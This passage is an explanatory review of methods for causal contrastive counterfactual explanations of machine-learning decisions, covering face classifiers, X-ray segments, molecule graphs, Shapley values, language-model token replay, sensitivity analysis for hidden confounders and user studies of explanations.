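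To find the right change, they trained a small neural network to alter the numbers as little as possible while getting a classifier of facial attributes to recognise the requested attribute in the new face. They then generated 200 faces, altered six attributes and recorded how the labels changed. More makeup, blonder hair and a younger look had high sufficiency scores for turning "unattractive" into "attractive". Among faces already labelled "attractive", the changes most likely to remove the label were baldness, a moustache and a more masculine appearance.

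Alipour and colleagues assumed that the six attributes were independent, but in their pictures other attributes changed along with the requested one. They first present this as a sign that the network produces realistic faces, but their conclusion more accurately calls it a drawback, which they hope to correct with a structural causal model. If most bald people in the generator's training pictures are men, the easiest way to make a woman's face balder may be to make it more masculine too. The score for baldness would then include part of the effect of sex, even though baldness doesn't cause a person's sex.

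They also tested the scores on a simple regression model with known coefficients, and the two agreed well. But baldness, moustaches and maleness all had negative coefficients in that model, so the results would still have looked right if the score for one had included part of the effect of another.

The scores use the opposite label as the foil. But because the network searches for a small change that produces the requested attribute, the faces it generates are closer to nearest counterfactual explanations than to causal ones.

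### Ageing the hair along with the face

Bjøru and colleagues did build a causal model of the concepts. They trained separate classifiers for age and attractiveness on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "young", "smiling" and "attractive". To draw the causal diagrams, they tested which labels were related in the data and had a large language model propose the direction of the arrows. In the diagram for age, being old makes grey hair and glasses more likely.

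They chose one set of equations that fitted the data and the diagram, and used it to calculate the probability that the decision would have been different. They also calculated the range of this probability across all sets of equations that fit, and its value if no concept affects any other.

| Change | Chosen equations | All equations that fit | No links between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One woman classed as young, had she been old | 12.1% | 12.1% to 13.8% | 0% |
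| All young people classed as young, had they been old | 97.2% | 97.0% to 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Young women without makeup classed as unattractive, had they worn it | 41.0% | 40.1% to 44.2% | 35.3% |

The woman in the first row has neither grey hair nor glasses. When the generator ages her face without adding either, the classifier still wrongly labels her young, but it labels her old if the generator also adds grey hair or glasses. The 12.1 per cent is therefore the probability that she would have had grey hair, glasses or both if she had been old. A method that ignores the links never adds either, so it gives zero.

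In the second row, the links hardly matter because an older face is nearly always enough to change the decision. The ranges are also much narrower than the 0 to 100 per cent range in the budgeting course example. For these questions, not knowing the equations is a small problem if the diagram is right and there is no hidden confounding.

The diagram has an arrow from gender to smiling, which Bjøru and colleagues defend as shorthand for social expectations that the labels don't record. They left out any link between age and gender, which are related in the data, on the grounds that the relation may come from how the photographs were selected. Someone who disagreed with either choice could get different scores from the same pictures.

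The generator causes more problems. It treats the whole original photograph as the "everything else" to hold fixed, but the photograph also shows the concepts, so the independence assumption fails. Bjøru and colleagues rely on the generator to replace every trace of the old values, and checked this by looking at the results. The generator also has only two age categories. If a woman is close to the border between them, a picture meant to change only her glasses may also make her look slightly younger, and the explanation may attribute the new decision to the glasses.

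Some of the scores look suspicious for this reason. Adding stubble to young women whom the classifier had labelled unattractive gave a 13.9 per cent probability that it would label them attractive. None of the women in that group had stubble, so the generator probably had few examples to learn from. Among people the classifier had labelled young, grey hair alone would have changed the label to old for 58 per cent of the men, compared with 18 per cent of the women. This difference may be a real bias in the classifier, but Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that the grey-haired pictures were of poorer quality, which may have contributed to such results.

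Even so, the scores can correct a misleading impression from a method that does not generate new pictures. TCAV, a popular measure of a classifier's sensitivity to a concept, ranked arched eyebrows as the most helpful change for both sexes. When Bjøru and colleagues changed only the eyebrows, the probability of a new label was 3.4 per cent for young women and 0.3 per cent for young men. They suggest that TCAV had picked up other features that tend to accompany arched eyebrows.

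### A "causal equation" for an X-ray

A doctor may only want to know which parts of an X-ray led a program to its diagnosis. This question is about the program, so answering it doesn't require a model of how the patient's body works.

*Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2023) presents a system called CLEAR Image. A generator produces a healthy version of an X-ray. CLEAR Image divides both versions into matching segments, replaces up to four segments at a time with their healthy counterparts, and runs the classifier on each resulting image. It then fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from which segments were replaced.

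In one example, the classifier diagnosed a patient with a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) with certainty. Replacing segment 4 or segment 11 alone did not change its output. Replacing both lowered the probability to 0.43, close to the regression's prediction of 0.44, and changed the diagnosis to "healthy". Altering one segment at a time would have suggested that neither mattered, much as the simple test of causation failed in the hiring example of Billy and Cindy.

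The regression can also show when either of two segments would be enough by itself, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. For another X-ray, the equation starts at −4.9 when every segment is healthy. Putting back the original segment 9 adds 11.7, giving a total of 6.8, or a probability of 99.9 per cent. Putting back segment 11 instead also raises the probability above 99 per cent. White and colleagues found overdetermination in 17 per cent of the X-rays.

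White and colleagues call the regression a "causal equation". The name is fair for the classifier, because the data come from interventions. They changed the image and reran the classifier, and replacing one segment leaves the others as they were. They also tested the method on artificial images that counted as "diseased" if they contained a square together with either a triangle or a thin-lined ellipse. In the example they describe, the regression recovered that rule.

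But the equation holds only for one X-ray, one healthy version of it and one way of dividing the X-ray into segments. It is also an approximation, so CLEAR Image reports how far the equation's predictions are from the classifier's outputs. The equation doesn't model the patient either. Draining the fluid might change several segments at once, and no coefficient represents that. White and colleagues accept this limit and say they aim to explain how the classifier behaves rather than to recommend actions.

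The system always has a foil, because the generator needs a specified alternative to draw. The system also depends heavily on the generated image. The generator altered parts of the X-rays outside the lungs, so White and colleagues had to cut out the generated lungs and paste them into the original images.

CLEAR Image was tested on 95 X-rays that a hospital doctor had marked. The segments it rated as important matched the doctor's marks 27 per cent better, on average, than the results of three other methods did. This is useful evidence only if the classifier relies on the parts of the image that a doctor would. If it had learned to rely on an irrelevant part, an accurate explanation would score badly.

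### Which bonds make a molecule dangerous

Graph neural networks take graphs as input, such as a molecule, where the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. To explain why a network classifies a compound as mutagenic, a method has to identify the part of the molecule responsible for that classification. In *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022) look for the part with the highest combined score for necessity and sufficiency.

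They can't assume monotonicity, because keeping some part of a molecule may make the prediction less likely than changing it would. Without monotonicity, the combined score has only a range, so they maximise its lowest possible value:

lowest score = probability of the prediction with only this part kept − probability of the prediction with this part changed,

or zero if the difference is negative. This is the same calculation as subtracting the approval rate with a poor credit history from the rate with a good one.

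In one of their examples, the network gives a probability of 0.93 that a compound is mutagenic when only the chosen part is kept. In three sample cases where the bonds, the atoms or both differ from the chosen part, the probabilities are 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, which average 0.41. If those cases are typical, the combined score is at least 0.93 − 0.41 = 0.52.

Cai and colleagues need no causal diagram of chemistry because they treat the neural network as its own structural causal model, in which each layer is a function of the layer before it. They still have to assign probabilities to the possible changes, and for lack of better information they make them all equally probable. Many of the resulting graphs could not exist as molecules. The "probability" they compute combines the network's confidence in its prediction with the random choice of a change, whereas in LEWIS it expresses ignorance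 about a person's background factors.

The foil here is any other prediction. That makes no difference with two classes, but one of the datasets has 20 types of scene, and there a user could not ask why the network predicted a dog rather than a boat.

Cai and colleagues tested their method on five datasets with a measure that combines necessity and sufficiency on a scale from 0 to 100. On the molecules, it scored 98.6, compared with 97.9 for the rival CF². On the scenes, it scored 78.8, below another rival's 92.6. The measure favours their method, which was designed to maximise much the same thing, so tests with known answers are more informative. In three artificial datasets with planted shapes, the method found 89, 80 and 75 per cent of the correct edges. It narrowly beat the best rival on the first and third and lost to it on the second.

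For the molecules, earlier researchers had treated two groups of atoms as the correct explanation. Cai and colleagues rejected this because only 76 per cent of compounds with one group and 53 per cent of those with the other are mutagenic.

### Dividing the credit

The methods so far show what would have happened if something had changed. The counterfactual Shapley values of Lee and colleagues instead measure how much each attribute contributed to an outcome. They require a causal model of the world when the attributes affect one another.

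Lee and colleagues first replace the ambiguous question "why?" with a *why query*, which specifies the outcome, what else is known about the case, and the variables that may appear in the explanation. They then define the *natural total effect* of a set of variables as the actual outcome minus the average outcome if those variables had taken their values from another randomly chosen case, while the background factors of the actual case stayed the same.

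The loan example shows the calculation for a single comparison. The refused applicant has an income of 20, savings of 5 and a total of 30. The other person, drawn at random, has an income of 40, savings of 14 and a total of 68. The difference in totals to explain is −38.

If the applicant had had the other person's income, her own savings would have risen to 11 and her total to 62. The effect of her income is therefore 30 − 62, or −32. Giving her the other person's savings as well raises the total to 68, so savings account for the remaining −6. The division is different if savings change first. The other person's savings of 14 with her own income of 20 make a total of 48, so savings account for −18 and income for −20. Neither order is more correct, so Lee and colleagues average over all orders.

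| Order | Credit to income | Credit to savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | −32 | −6 |
| Savings first | −20 | −18 |
| Average | −26 | −12 |

If income did not affect savings, the credits would be −20 and −18 in either order. The causal model moves some of the credit from savings to income because her low income is one reason for her low savings.

The full method repeats this for many randomly drawn cases, so that common values get less credit. Oxygen is a cause of a forest fire, but nearly every forest has oxygen, so giving this one another forest's oxygen changes almost nothing. Few forests have just had a lightning strike, so the lightning gets most of the credit. The method considers sets of variables because changing one variable at a time misses some causes. If both rain and a sprinkler have wetted the grass, removing either one leaves it wet.

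Lee and colleagues prove that their values meet three requirements:

- *Causal admissibility*: a variable gets no credit if changing it could not have affected the outcome in any situation consistent with the evidence.
- *Explanatory power*: a variable gets some credit whenever any other admissible method would give it some. They prove this for almost all causal models rather than all, presumably because positive and negative contributions can cancel out.
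- *Normality*: when a cause has the same effect in two situations, it gets more credit in the one where it is more unusual.

These requirements are sensible, but others might choose different ones from Lee and colleagues. An applicant may care more about which attributes she can change than about which are unusual. The values also have no named foil, because the method averages over all the alternatives. The applicant cannot learn from a credit of −26 how probable approval would have been with a higher income, so it is not a causal contrastive counterfactual.

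### Coloured digits and a closed mouth

Lee and colleagues compared their values with two existing kinds of Shapley value, one based on observation and the other on interventions. In their first experiment, the colour of a handwritten digit was strongly related to which digit it was, and zeros were always white. One classifier learned from the coloured images and could rely on colour, while the other could not because it first converted every image to grey.

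The observational values were identical for the two classifiers, so they cannot show whether a classifier relies on colour. The interventional value for colour was zero for the grey classifier and nonzero for the other. But it was also nonzero for images of the digit 0, where changing the hue has no effect because the digit is white. Interventional values average over all digits instead of using what is known about the one in the picture.

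The counterfactual values gave colour no credit in the grey classifier. For the zeros in the other classifier, Lee and colleagues could give only ranges, all of which included zero. They count these as correct, but a range that includes zero is also consistent with some effect.

The second experiment used photographs of faces and classifiers that predict whether a person's mouth is open. Smiling often opens the mouth, so a classifier may learn to look for a smile instead. Lee and colleagues trained one classifier on the ordinary data and another on data reweighted so that smiling and open mouths were unrelated.

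They then took a photograph of the actor Ryan Gosling smiling with his mouth closed. They assume that a smile can open a mouth but never close one, so his smile had no effect on his mouth and should have had none on the second classifier. Both existing kinds of Shapley value still assigned credit to the smile, while the counterfactual value was indistinguishable from zero. For the first classifier, the counterfactual value was positive, as they expected.

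Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on 20 photographs for each combination of smiling and having an open mouth. When only one of the two was present, the counterfactual values clearly distinguished the classifiers, while the other values generally did not. The error bars reflect only the sampling of photographs, not possible mistakes in the causal diagram or the assumption about smiles. Lee and colleagues also judged the results by what they expected each classifier to do.

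### Changing what a language model reads

Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess covering letters, and a refused applicant asks whether it would have approved her if she had been a man. The foil is approval. There are two ways to produce the counterfactual letter.

The first is to change only the words that reveal her sex, such as "waitress" to "waiter", and run the model again. This shows whether the lender's model reacts to those words, and it needs no model of the world. It resembles the word-deleting method of Martens and Provost.

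The second is to write the letter she would have written as a man. As a man, she might have had different jobs and described them differently. Writing this letter requires everything the face examples required, including a causal model of how a person's sex affects a career. Another language model could write a fluent version, but it would have to guess which details to change. A letter that mentions engineering instead of nursing might reflect the effect of sex on careers, or only a correlation between the two in the model's training data.

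Researchers have been generating altered texts for years. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) lists uses including sentiment analysis, question answering and story rewriting. An explanation needs more than fluency, because two equally fluent texts can answer different questions.

### Replaying a language model's luck

Running a language model again with a slightly different prompt doesn't show what it would have written the first time with that prompt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the text might have changed even with the old prompt.

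In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), Chatzi and others solve this by treating the random choices as background factors. A language model gives every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, a score. One way to choose among them is to add a separate random number to each score and take the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a particular bell-like curve, the *Gumbel distribution*, each token wins exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. The text is then a fixed function of the prompt, the model and the random numbers, so the three steps apply:

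1. Abduction recovers the random numbers. If nobody saved them, the program draws a set that would have produced the actual text.
2. Action changes the prompt.
3. Prediction generates the text again with the same random numbers.

Suppose the model can write only A or B. With the original prompt, A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4. With the new prompt, these become 0.7 and 0.3. If the model wrote A with the original prompt, it would certainly have written A with the new one too, because the change favours A. Chatzi and others call this property *counterfactual stability*. If the model wrote B, it would have written B again with probability 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or three quarters, which is the same calculation as under monotonicity.

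The result depends on how the program uses its random numbers. Another program might draw a single number between 0 and 1, and write A with the original prompt if the number is below 0.6 and with the new prompt if it is above 0.3. The probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.7. But if this program wrote A the first time, its number was below 0.6, and it would write A again only half the time. No amount of text would show which of the two programs was running, so the Gumbel method relies on an assumption about this. But the engineers who run a language model can look up how their program chooses tokens, unlike a lender guessing at an applicant's savings equation.

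The method can produce a causal contrastive counterfactual if given a foil. If the model wrote "refuse" and the foil is "approve", a developer could draw many sets of random numbers that lead to "refuse" with the original prompt, replay each with the new prompt, and count how often the model writes "approve". This requires no model of the world, because the question is only about the language model.

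Keeping the random numbers can also preserve the choice of token when its meaning has changed. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that replaying them always makes the token the model chose more probable than it would otherwise be under the new prompt. In the example, B rises from 0.3 to 0.75. If A means "approve" and B means "refuse" in the original prompt, and the new prompt swaps them, the replay still favours B, which now means "approve".

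The same approach works for changes to the model itself. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), Ravfogel and others apply it to techniques that disable part of a language model or alter its internal representation of a concept. Because the random numbers stay the same, any difference between the texts generated before and after the change comes from the technique rather than chance. They found that commonly used techniques have considerable unwanted side effects. A developer who disables a model's representation of gender to test whether it affects a decision might therefore also change something else that affects the decision.

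*Gumbel Machine* uses recovered random numbers to generate altered versions of students' writing, with a setting for how closely the new text should resemble the original. The language model is a substitute for the student who wrote the original, so the recovered numbers are the ones the model would have needed to produce her text, not a record of how she wrote it. There is no reason to think these numbers would stay the same if she had learned to write differently.

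## Testing an answer that cannot be observed

A lender that predicts an applicant will repay her loan can wait to see whether she does. But it cannot check by observation whether it would have approved her if her income had been 30 instead of 20, because there is no record of a decision about her at the higher income. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a given cause. *From What Ifs to Insights* uses the statistician Holland's term for this difficulty, the *fundamental problem of causal inference*.

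Researchers in causal inference usually avoid the problem by estimating averages, for example from randomised experiments. Researchers in explainable AI explain individual decisions, but most ask only how a model's output would change, which they can find out by running the model again. Neither approach is enough for a causal contrastive counterfactual about an applicant's finances, because the counterfactual concerns one person or a narrow group and also the world outside the model.

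The usual measures of quality don't test whether the answer is correct. According to *From What Ifs to Insights*, researchers in causal inference report standard errors and check whether their estimates hold when the analysis changes. Those in explainable AI measure how realistic a counterfactual is, how close it is to the actual case, how few attributes it changes and whether it still holds after the model changes. An explanation can do well on all these explainable AI measures and still give the applicant the wrong income.

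Some assumptions precede the diagram. One is that the imagined change has only one version. A pay rise and a second job could both bring the applicant's income to 30, but the second job might also require paying for childcare, which would leave her with lower savings. Another is that a change for one person doesn't affect anyone else. If thousands of applicants had earned more, the lender might have raised its threshold.

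### What a pass shows

Researchers who simulate their own data can calculate the true counterfactual from the equations they wrote. They can then compare it with the answer from a method that is given only the data and whatever else it would normally have. Galhotra and colleagues tested LEWIS in this way. Maringgele could tell that one program's ranges often missed the true score only because he had simulated the data himself. A failure like this shows that a method can go wrong even in a world that someone fully understands. If a method passes, the test shows that it works in worlds like the simulated one, and researchers tend to simulate worlds that satisfy their method's assumptions. Simulations are more useful when they break an assumption on purpose and measure how much the results worsen.

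Real records can test a causal diagram only where it leaves out an arrow. The diagram of income, savings and the lender's decision has an arrow between every pair, so it doesn't predict that any two of them are unrelated, and no pattern in the records could contradict it. If inheritance is added with an arrow to savings but no link to income, the diagram predicts that income and inheritance are unrelated. If people with larger inheritances earn more, an arrow or a common cause is missing.

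Passing this test is weaker evidence, because other diagrams may predict the same independences and a small dataset may not reveal a real relationship. With 50 records and the usual 5 per cent significance level, a standard test would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about seven times in ten.

A stricter test is to predict the result of an intervention before making it. Suppose the diagram and past records imply that a budgeting course would raise the share of people with enough savings from 40 to 50 per cent. If a randomised trial shows no change, something in the diagram or the estimates is wrong, but the trial doesn't show what. If the trial shows a rise to 50 per cent, the lender has good evidence about the course's average effect, but not about how many people it helped and how many it harmed.

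When a trial is impossible, a rule with a sharp cutoff can sometimes take its place. If a government pays a grant to everyone who earns less than 22, people just below and just above that figure should be alike in most other ways. A difference in their savings then shows how savings respond to extra money. The comparison fails if people under-report their incomes to get the grant, but that would produce an unusually large number of reported incomes just under 22. *From What Ifs to Insights* describes a standard test for such bunching. This is one of the few cases in which data can directly challenge an assumption behind a causal estimate.

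The remaining test is to change an assumption and recalculate. The first applicant would have needed an income of 29.375 if her background factor adds to her savings, 30 if it multiplies them, and 35 if her income doesn't affect her savings. A higher income would have got her the loan under all three assumptions, but 29.375 would have been enough only under the first.

A stable answer can still be wrong, because all the versions may share a mistake. When the versions give different answers, one of those answers may be right, but the person giving it needs a reason to prefer the version that produced it.

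### Adding a hidden common cause

*Sensitivity analysis* means recalculating an answer under different assumptions. Researchers often leave it out, even in medicine. *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding using Partial Correlations* (2023) cites a check of major medical journals from January 2012, in which 36 of 135 articles with statistical analysis included a sensitivity analysis. In three leading journals in 2017, only 4 of 64 observational studies had a formal sensitivity analysis that went beyond checking the choice of statistical model.

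In the credit history example, the lender approves 80 per cent of applicants with a good history and 30 per cent of those with a poor one. This gives a necessity score of 0.625 if monotonicity holds and credit history and approval have no common cause.

Suppose that wealthy parents help people keep a good credit history and also give them savings, which the lender's model takes into account. The auditor's records contain only credit histories and decisions. We need two numbers to describe how strong this hidden cause is. Suppose 70 per cent of applicants with a good history have wealthy parents, compared with 30 per cent of those with a poor one, a gap of 40 percentage points. Suppose also that, among applicants with a poor history, the lender approves those with wealthy parents 30 percentage points more often than the rest.

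1. The lender approves 30 per cent of applicants with a poor history overall. To fit the two numbers, it must approve 51 per cent of those with wealthy parents and 21 per cent of the others.
2. If the applicants with a good history had had a poor one, they would still have had the same parents. The lender would have approved 0.7 × 51 + 0.3 × 21, or 42 per cent of them.
3. The lender actually approved 80 per cent of them, so 38 per cent owe their approval to their history. The necessity score is 38 ÷ 80, or 0.475.

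In general, the score is

necessity = (0.8 − 0.3 − gap × effect) ÷ 0.8,

where the gap is the difference in how common wealthy parents are, and the effect is the difference they make to approval with a poor history. The table gives the score for other strengths.

| Effect on approval | Gap of 20 points | Gap of 40 points | Gap of 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.55 |
| 30 points | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.40 |
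| 50 points | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

From these results, an auditor could defend the claim that credit history matters to some applicants, but could not say with much confidence that most approved applicants with a good history got their loans because of it. To show that credit history made no difference to anyone, a critic would need a hidden cause whose gap and effect multiply to 0.5, such as 71 percentage points each. To bring the score below a half, the product only has to exceed 0.1.

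A hidden cause can also make the score too low. If wealthy parents were 40 points *less* common among applicants with a good history, correcting for the same 30-point effect would raise the score to 0.775. All these figures assume monotonicity. Without it, the score of 0.475 becomes a range from 0.475 to 0.725.

The auditor cannot measure the two strengths from the data, but can compare them with those of a recorded cause. In the earlier version of this example, the share of older applicants was 33 percentage points higher among those with a good history, and the lender approved older applicants 30 percentage points more often. Leaving age out of the records would have raised the score from 0.5 to 0.625. The auditor can ask someone who knows the lending business whether any unrecorded cause is likely to be as strong as age.

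### Less to specify

An expert may not know how common wealthy parents are in each group. The method in *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies* (Peña, 2023) needs only the lowest and highest rates of the outcome in any group that the hidden cause might define. Suppose an expert is sure that, whatever the hidden cause, the lender approves between 20 and 50 per cent of applicants with a poor history in every such group. The lender would then have approved between 20 and 50 per cent of the applicants with a good history if they had had a poor one. With monotonicity, the necessity score is between 0.375 and 0.75, a wider range than if the expert could say more about the hidden cause.

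Peña illustrates the approach with an invented treatment for a disease. Patients from a minority group are more likely both to receive the treatment and to survive, but the law forbids hospitals to record who belongs to the group. The combined score is the share of patients who would survive only with the treatment. Based on the hospitals' records alone, it could be anywhere between 0 and nearly 0.8. Someone with a rough idea of the lowest and highest survival rates could narrow this to between 0.15 and 0.65. With the exact rates, Peña's formulas give 0.26 to 0.56. If the hospitals could record group membership, the range would be 0.30 to 0.42, and the remaining uncertainty would come from not knowing the structural equations.

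Records sometimes contain a *proxy*, a stand-in for the hidden cause. Suppose the lender never recorded age but did record who applied by post, as 80 per cent of older applicants do and 30 per cent of younger ones. Comparing only people who applied in the same way lowers the necessity score from 0.625 to about 0.6, but the correct score is 0.5. An auditor who adjusts for a weak proxy may therefore trust a score that is still wrong. However, Peña shows that the auditor can use the records to tell whether the adjusted score is too high or too low under two conditions. The hidden cause and the proxy must each have two values, and the proxy must be related to credit history and the decision only through the hidden cause. In this example, the auditor could report that the score is at most about 0.6.

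Many methods of sensitivity analysis need further assumptions that no one can test. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) proposes a method that makes no assumptions about any hidden causes, although users still have to decide how strong those causes could plausibly be.

### How few methods researchers had tested on people

A correct explanation is of little use to an applicant who misunderstands it. In 2021, Keane and others reviewed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations and found that only 21 per cent tested a particular method on users and about 7 per cent compared one method with another. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) still relied on those percentages, which suggests that nobody had published an updated count. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) reports that many of the user tests compared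 counterfactuals only with giving no explanation.

Developers have mostly relied on automatic measures instead. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared people's ratings of counterfactual explanations with the standard measures. The measures did not capture important aspects of what people thought made an explanation good, and combining more of them did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings. *Designing User-Centric Metrics* describes a similar result from Tominaga and others (2024), who found that users often did not prefer the explanations that made the smallest and fewest changes.

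People's ratings are not a test of correctness either. In the experiment in *From Facts to Foils* (2025), participants chose between explanations of a smart home's behaviour. The researchers reminded them before each scene that all the explanations were correct. This is a sensible way to study preferences about wording, but the preferences could not reflect which explanation was true.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

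Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, measured satisfaction and understanding separately. Their 127 participants used a simulated app that calculates whether someone has drunk too much to drive, based on their weight, sex, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether their stomach is full. Participants first predicted the app's decision in 40 cases and saw the right answer after each. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit after 3 units instead of 4. Another saw a "because" sentence with the same content, and a control group saw only the decision. All three groups then predicted 40 new decisions without help.

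Across both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6 per cent of the time, the "because" group 61.4 per cent and the control group 59.0 per cent. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, and it amounts to about two more correct answers in 40. The counterfactual group was much more satisfied than the "because" group, averaging 27.8 out of 40 compared with 22.8, and trusted the app more. But it was not significantly more satisfied or trusting than the control group, so the gap may come from people disliking "because" sentences that tell them little.

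Warren and colleagues also found that people learned more about attributes with two categories than about numerical ones. From the first phase to the second, predictions improved for cases about sex and stomach fullness, but not for weight, units or drinking time. If this is also true of lending, applicants may learn more from a statement about a good or poor credit history than from one about an income of 29.375.

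In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) ran four experiments, each with 173 to 186 participants. Half used the drinking app, and half used an app with the same logic that judged whether unfamiliar chemicals were safe to handle. In the first experiment, people rated counterfactuals as more helpful than "because" sentences, but they predicted the app's decisions no better with counterfactuals than with "because" sentences.

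In the second experiment, participants made a decision instead of a prediction. They imagined that the data described themselves and chose whether to drive or handle the chemical. Those who had seen counterfactuals agreed with the app somewhat more often, but the effect was small and uneven. Counterfactuals did better on 8 of the 16 cases, worse on 6 and about the same on 2. They helped when the app's answer was "under the limit" or "safe", while "because" sentences helped when it was "over the limit" or "unsafe". A refusal is also a bad outcome, so a counterfactual may not be the better form of explanation for a refused applicant.

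In the last two experiments, Celar and Byrne reversed all the app's decisions and explanations. Participants using the drinking app noticed that something was wrong, rating the explanations as less helpful and agreeing with the app in only 42 or 43 per cent of cases. With the unfamiliar chemicals, participants agreed with the app about half the time, as they would have by guessing. Counterfactuals were no better than "because" sentences at exposing the errors. Most applicants don't know how a lender's model works, so they are probably like the participants judging chemicals and could easily miss a mistaken causal diagram.

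An explanation can even do harm if it raises people's confidence but not their understanding. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. People who saw contrastive explanations thought they understood the app better, but they could not predict its advice any better and tended to follow that advice even when it was wrong.

### Explanations from a real causal model

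In these experiments, a "causal" explanation was only a sentence containing "because". *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations that used a structural causal model to explain the actions of a program that had learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II by trial and error. The researchers drew the model's diagram of nine variables by hand and estimated its equations from the program's games. A participant could ask, for example, why the program had built supply depots rather than barracks, and the system compared the consequences of the two actions in the model.

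The 120 participants, 30 in each of four groups, then watched new clips and predicted the program's next action. They scored two points for a right answer and one for "I don't know", for a maximum of 16. The group with causal explanations averaged 10.90, compared with 8.53 for the group with no explanation and 8.97 for a group that learned only which variables an action was likely to increase. Both differences were statistically significant. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the two comparison groups had learned very little. The fourth group, whose explanations used a more detailed causal diagram, averaged 10.20, which was not significantly better than the group with no explanation. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

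This is the best evidence here that a causal model can help people understand a system, but it doesn't show why. The causal explanations also included the program's goal and part of the diagram. A fairer comparison would give another group the same information with the causal links left out or wrong. The equations also predicted the program's actions unusually well in this game, getting 94.7 per cent of them right, compared with about 57 per cent for a simulated walking robot.

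People may find an explanation useful without understanding the program better. *ACTER* (2024) presents a method that explains a learned program's failure by showing sequences of earlier actions that could have prevented it. It reports that users found these sequences more useful, detailed and actionable than explanations they could not act on, but were no better at finding and correcting the program's failures.

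None of this tests whether people understand the distinguishing feature of a causal contrastive counterfactual in lending, which is that other attributes would have changed too. Chou and colleagues use *causability*, a term coined by Holzinger and others, to mean how well an explanation gives a person causal understanding in a particular setting. A test of causability might tell a refused applicant that an income of 29.375 would have been enough, then ask whether she would still get the loan if she spent all the extra money. If she says yes, she has missed that the answer depends on other attributes changing with her income, which is the part of the explanation that required a causal model.

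### Whether people understand a range

Warren and colleagues, Celar and Byrne, and Madumal and colleagues all gave participants definite statements about what would have happened, so their results don't show whether people understand a range such as "a probability between 62.5 and 87.5 per cent". An applicant might take the midpoint as the real answer. The range comes from not knowing the structural equations, but she might suppose that the lender could narrow it by collecting more records.

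People may find such results hard to understand. *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis* lists difficulty in understanding and communicating the results among the reasons why researchers themselves rarely carry out sensitivity analyses. Counts of people might be clearer: "Of 100 approved applicants with a good history, at least 62 and perhaps as many as 88 would have been refused with a poor one." A developer could test this by asking people what they would do next, or whether the statement proves that a particular applicant would have been refused. Asking how satisfied they are would not show whether they understood the statement.

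### Judging a given explanation

Suppose an auditor reports that approved applicants with a good credit history would have had a 62.5 per cent probability of refusal if their history had been poor. A reader can ask about six things:

- The foil. Here it is outright refusal, so the figure says nothing about whether the lender would have offered a smaller loan.
- The population. The figure describes all approved applicants with a good history. It may be far too high or too low for any one of them.
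- The diagram and its source. This one assumes that nothing affects both credit history and the decision. The auditor should name whoever made that judgement and give their reasons.
- The assumptions that the data cannot test. The calculation needs monotonicity and the absence of hidden common causes.
- The range. Without monotonicity, the probability could be anywhere from 62.5 to 87.5 per cent.
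- The result of the stability check. A hidden cause with a gap of 40 points and an effect of 30 points would lower the figure to 47.5 per cent, even with monotonicity.
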